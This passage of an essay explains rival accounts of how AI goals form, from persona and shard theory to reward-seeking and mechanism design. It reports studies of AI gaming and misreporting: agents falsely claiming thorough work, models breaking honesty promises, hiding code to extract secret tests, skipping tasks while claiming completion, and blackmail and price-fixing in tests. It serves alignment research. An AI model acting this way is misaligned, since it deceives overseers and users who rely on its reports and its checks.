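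Training doesn't literally apply this formula, but the idea explains a result that surprised many researchers. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the model began to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Other researchers found that this didn't happen if the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting. A conscientious programmer would also write flawed code when asked to, so the examples no longer suggest malice.

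Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of activity grew stronger after this kind of harmful training. Strengthening the pattern increased the misbehaviour, and suppressing it made the misbehaviour less common. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Anthropic has identified similar patterns, which it calls persona vectors, that control character traits.

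On this account, the purchasing agent gave a false report because the Assistant has become a slightly dishonest character, so the developers should look for training examples that a dishonest person would have produced. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that has to keep its system prompt secret. Training it to deny having one may make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, so it is better to train it to say that it can't reveal the prompt. Developers can also add role models to the training text. Tice and colleagues found that an assistant behaved better when its pre-training text included more descriptions of well-behaved AIs, and worse when it included more descriptions of badly behaved ones.

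The theory is hard to refute, however, because almost any strange behaviour can be explained as a failed attempt to portray a character. When Claude Haiku 4.5 said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then immediately said that it was correct, it didn't behave much like any human character. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant and failing, and they may be right.

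They are also unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals. The network might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, or like an actor who plays the part for private reasons. In a simulated business where Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise profits, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A persona could explain this, since a ruthless businessperson might do the same, but so could training that rewarded whatever achieved the stated goal.

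The two explanations may be connected. Geodesic, a research group, uses a toy model to show how a model's character before heavy reinforcement learning can affect what that training amplifies. One reason is that training can reward only behaviour that occurs. If a model tries an honest approach nine times as often as a dishonest one, and both are equally likely to succeed, the honest approach earns nine times as many rewards. An initial advantage can therefore grow, which is a reason to work on character before reinforcement learning begins.

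### Drives that depend on the situation

Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, starts from rewards instead of characters. When a reward arrives, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it, mainly for similar situations. Over time, this builds up many separate influences on behaviour, called shards, each active in certain contexts. A person might be patient with children and short-tempered in traffic for a similar reason, without a single goal that explains both.

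Training on shopping tasks could give the purchasing agent a tendency to complete orders, and training on chats could give it a tendency to reassure users. The agent would then stop searching after one website because of the first tendency and describe the search as thorough because of the second, without any plan to deceive anyone.

The clearest evidence for shard theory comes from a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze's layout. Turner and colleagues found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese, and they could partly redirect the network by changing these channels. The network therefore had several goals that depended on context. Language models are much more complicated,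 but the contrast between Claude Sonnet 4's good behaviour in chats and its blackmail in agent tests is at least consistent with shard theory.

In 2022, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked why a capable system should have one fixed final goal at all. In much of the older theory, an intelligent system can question any belief or plan but never its final goal. People don't seem to work like this. Someone may study medicine to please their parents, come to care about patients, and years later give up medicine to paint. They use much the same reasoning to change their goals as to work out how to achieve them. If people can be intelligent and still change their final goals, the claim that very capable machines can't needs an argument.

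One reply is that a system with conflicting drives wastes effort and will tend to become more consistent, but the coherence theorems support only a limited version of this. A better reply is that any fixed set of habits will sometimes score worse than working out what would score highest, and training should then shift the network towards working it out. This argument is sound but incomplete, because training is finite and habits may score so well that the shift never happens. Researchers can test whether the shift happens.

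Shard theory implies that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Developers would need to test models in many kinds of situation and track which tendencies each kind of training strengthens. They would also have a reason to instil good tendencies early, before a model is capable enough to plan around its training.

### Acting for the grader

Reward-seeking most directly challenges the idea that training on good tasks produces good goals. A reward-seeking model internally represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score behaves identically to one that aims to help whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

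Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, while users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents said the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

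Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If *R* is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, the measure is

Δ = logit *R*(grader prefers double, users single) − logit *R*(grader prefers single, users double)

where logit *p* is again ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to put the grader and the users in conflict, because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users shared it. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short programming tasks, the method identified the right one each time.

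They then applied it to versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users, leadership and a fictional European law against one another, the balance among the three changed little across versions.

The most worrying result comes from a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped.

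| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what the grader rewarded, but a developer who saw only the 9 per cent figure might have concluded that it had made the model more trustworthy. The 87 per cent figure is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had read any of the documents.

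Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, it increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, even though the cheating had nothing to do with coding style.

These results may not apply to all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December 2026 post by vigji, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This was one person's project for a training course, and Olmo 3 is a much weaker model than o3, so both findings could be correct. Højmark and colleagues themselves say a model may seek reward in coding tasks, where training makes the grader obvious, but not in ordinary chats. They also did not test the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

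Newer models show signs of the same tendency, though. The evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. The model's rate of detected cheating was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in that set-up. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

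If the purchasing agent is a reward-seeker, it wrote the false report because it expected the grader to read the report and ignore the browsing record. Penalising such reports might only teach it that graders now check the record. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to remove because a model that predicts its grader perfectly gets full marks, which leaves training nothing to correct. Their test can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other goal. The difference would matter most when nobody was grading. The priorities for researchers are to make graders reward what people want and to measure reward-seeking throughout training.

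### Why varied training may make this worse

When a goal generalises badly, developers usually make training more varied. If the cheese had appeared all over the maze, training would not have favoured heading for the corner. But variety may strengthen reward-seeking, because the grader is present in every environment.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, puts this forward as a hypothesis: more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

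Suppose, for example, that a training run has 100,000 attempts split evenly across its environments, and that a model needs about 1,000 attempts to learn either a trick that works in one environment or a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. With 10 environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts at each trick and can learn them all. With 10,000 environments, it gets only 10 attempts at each trick, which is too few, but it can still learn the general habit because all 100,000 attempts count towards it.

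The post studies this competition in a toy model. In each attempt, the simulated learner either reasons about the grader (reward-seeking) or relies on a task-specific skill. It improves faster at whichever approach it uses more, and the improvement partly carries over to similar environments. Reward-seeking could take over even if it was very rare at first, given enough environments. The number of environments needed increased as the initial rate of reward-seeking decreased, roughly following a power law.

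The conclusion assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and that this skill transfers at least as well as the local ones. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help the learner when it reasons about the grader, which is probably unrealistic, according to the post. Testing the hypothesis will require measurements of real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework that could help by quantifying the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

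A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments too, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Working out what a user wants is similarly useful, so varied training should strengthen that habit as well. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over it only where the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want. The argument therefore supports checking graders more carefully as the number of environments grows, more than it supports limiting variety.

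### Looking successful

A model could also give false reports without representing a grader at all. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from earlier in 2026, describes one researcher's experience of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects. The models often skipped the harder parts of a task and then produced a long list of what they had done. When the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and try further experiments, it often left out substantial parts without saying so. But if the researcher asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. When another AI pointed out the gaps, the model might call them a documented limitation or cite a deadline that didn't exist.

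The post calls this apparent-success-seeking and tentatively attributes it to poor grading of work that is hard to check. Suppose that half of all honest attempts at a difficult step visibly fail, and that the grader notices a skipped step only 30 per cent of the time. Skipping the step then passes 70 per cent of the time and attempting it 50 per cent, so training favours skipping it.

Redwood Research thinks most of this behaviour comes from a jumble of motivations that happened to do well in training, rather than from a single strategy of reward-seeking, and doubts that it is deliberate sabotage. This view is closer to shard theory. One way to test between the two explanations could be to lead the agent to believe that the grader checks the browsing record. A reward-seeking agent should then stop giving false reports, while an agent with an ingrained habit of overselling its work might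 continue.

This evidence is weaker than the o3 experiment because it is mostly one heavy user's impressions. The tasks were also near the limit of what the models could do, so some of the failures may have been due to a lack of ability. The post reports that some people found the problem less severe in OpenAI's Codex. It gives a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced on comparable tasks within a year, and a 45 per cent chance that it will be almost gone. But it predicts that similar problems will persist where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

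Much alignment research is hard to check, so a model that pursues the appearance of success could produce safety research that looks better than it is. A second AI reviewer helps, but Redwood Research found that reviewers often believed the first model's account of its own work and missed cheating unless someone told them what to look for. The natural priority is finding better ways to grade work that is hard to check. The post also warns that a more capable model might pursue the appearance of success over longer periods, tamper with later checks and eventually try to take control of them.

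### The case for keeping the maximiser

Steven Byrnes accepts that most current language models aren't scheming maximisers, but he doesn't expect this to last. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that a system's safety depends on where its abilities come from.

A language model acquires most of its abilities by imitation, because pre-training directly makes it tend to write what people wrote. A person who sees a man queueing for ice cream, by contrast, learns how to get ice cream but will join the queue only if they want some. Byrnes attributes about 99 per cent of a current model's competent behaviour to imitation, and illustrates this with rough guesses at the chance that a model will produce a difficult mathematical proof.

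| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pre-training | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After training with verifiable rewards | 30% |

Pre-training accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten between a success rate of 10⁻⁵⁰ and one of 30 per cent. But the last stage turns a model that nearly always fails into one that succeeds almost a third of the time. There is also some evidence that long reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it never solved before, however many attempts it made. The 99 per cent figure therefore probably understates how much rewards already matter.

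Byrnes thinks models learn sincere kindness by imitating human writing, because people who write kindly are rarely plotting to betray someone. Suppose that after pre-training, 60 per cent of a model's behaviour is kind and stays kind, 5 per cent is kind only until betrayal becomes worthwhile, and 35 per cent is rude or incoherent. Human feedback removes most of the rude and incoherent behaviour, but the people giving it can't tell the two kinds of kindness apart, so their ratio stays at 12 to 1. Training with verifiable rewards then selects for success by any means, and Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share. The late version of o3 fits the direction of this prediction, although breaking a promise to finish a coding task is much milder than plotting against people.

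Byrnes expects the real danger to come from a future type of AI that learns and plans as the brain does. It would learn nothing by direct imitation, and its motivations would come from a reward function written in code. It would understand people very well, but without a built-in equivalent of human social instincts, it would have no more reason to care about them than about any other part of its surroundings. Byrnes thinks that if such a system seemed kind, it would almost certainly be pretending, unless someone had invented better alignment methods first. This is close to Bostrom's picture of an agent that pursues its goal regardless of human interests.

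The argument is persuasive about systems of that type, but nobody has built one, and language models have kept improving since Byrnes wrote it. Their progress could make another part of his argument more urgent. He expects that if language models become superintelligent, it will take far more selection for competence, which would weaken the influence of human text. Byrnes earlier planned to set an AI's values directly, but he now researches how to write a reward function that would make an AI value kindness for its own sake. He describes the problem as unsolved.

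### What a utility function is still good for

Economists have long used utility functions to predict people's choices without assuming that anyone's brain contains one. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) take the same approach to AI in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules and rewards for agents whose aims and knowledge are hidden. Bergemann et al. point out that an auctioneer can raise money without understanding how bidders' brains produce their bids.

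On a literal reading, an AI's "preferences" are the rewards from its training, but these rewards are so complicated that the resulting preferences remain obscure. On a metaphorical reading, "preferences" is only shorthand for coherent behaviour, so a model that makes stable choices acts as if it had a utility function. Decision theorists also use utility as a standard for how an agent ought to choose. A company could decide that a day's delay is worth $20 and judge its agent's purchases by that standard, whatever motivates the agent.

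In Bergemann and colleagues' examples, the best action is a number θ that the AI knows more about than the designer. The designer's payoff from action *a* is −(*a* − θ)², and the AI's is −(*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. Suppose a school needs 50 reams of paper and *b* is 6, so the AI orders 56. The designer can correct this by taking 12 points from the AI's payoff for every ream it orders. The AI then maximises −(*a* − 56)² − 12*a* by ordering 50.

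If the designer knows only that the bias is either 2 or 10, with equal probability, the same penalty produces an order of 46 or 54. The average loss is 16, compared with 52 without the penalty. The penalty removes the average bias but not the uncertainty about it, so understanding a model better is valuable even if its average behaviour stays the same. The calculation is the same whether the bias comes from a character, a habit or a belief about the grader.

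Bergemann and colleagues also study tests in which an AI can hide abilities but can't fake ones it lacks. If more capable AIs are less biased, the designer can use test results to set each AI's permissions and do as well as if she knew its abilities and bias. If more capable AIs are more biased, testing doesn't help, and she should give every AI the same set of permitted actions. The models of motivation matter here because they give different reasons to expect bias to rise or fall with ability.

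This approach is limited by the paper's assumption that an AI responds to incentives in a stable way. The paper acknowledges that an AI's preferences will usually depend on its instructions. If shard theory is right, *b* could also differ between shopping and programming, and a penalty that worked in one setting could fail in the other. A utility function would then be a useful summary of behaviour in a particular setting, but designers would have to check it again when the setting changes.

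These accounts can all be true of the same model. For example, a well-meaning character could acquire bad habits from poor grading and later learn to reason about the grader. The accounts still call for different work because they locate the goal in different places.

| Model | Where the goal sits | Expected failure | Where alignment effort should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximiser | One utility function, either stored in the system or implied by its choices | Pursues a slightly wrong goal to extremes and resists correction | Choosing and limiting the goal, and keeping the system open to correction |
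| Persona | The character that the network portrays | Training suggests a bad character, or a good one gives way in unfamiliar situations | Training text, role models and what each example implies about the character |
| Context-dependent drives | Many tendencies in the weights, each active in certain situations | Behaves well in one setting and badly in another | Testing in many settings, and tracking which tendencies training strengthens |
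| Reward-seeking | Beliefs about what the grader rewards | Cheats where the grader is wrong, and becomes unpredictable where there is no grader | More accurate graders, and measuring reward-seeking during training |
| Apparent-success-seeking | A jumble of habits that earned good marks | Presents poor or unfinished work as complete | Better grading of work that is hard to check, and independent review |
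| Future brain-like planner | Wants that develop from a coded reward function | Satisfies the reward literally, and feigns kindness while that is useful | Reward functions that make kindness valuable for its own sake |
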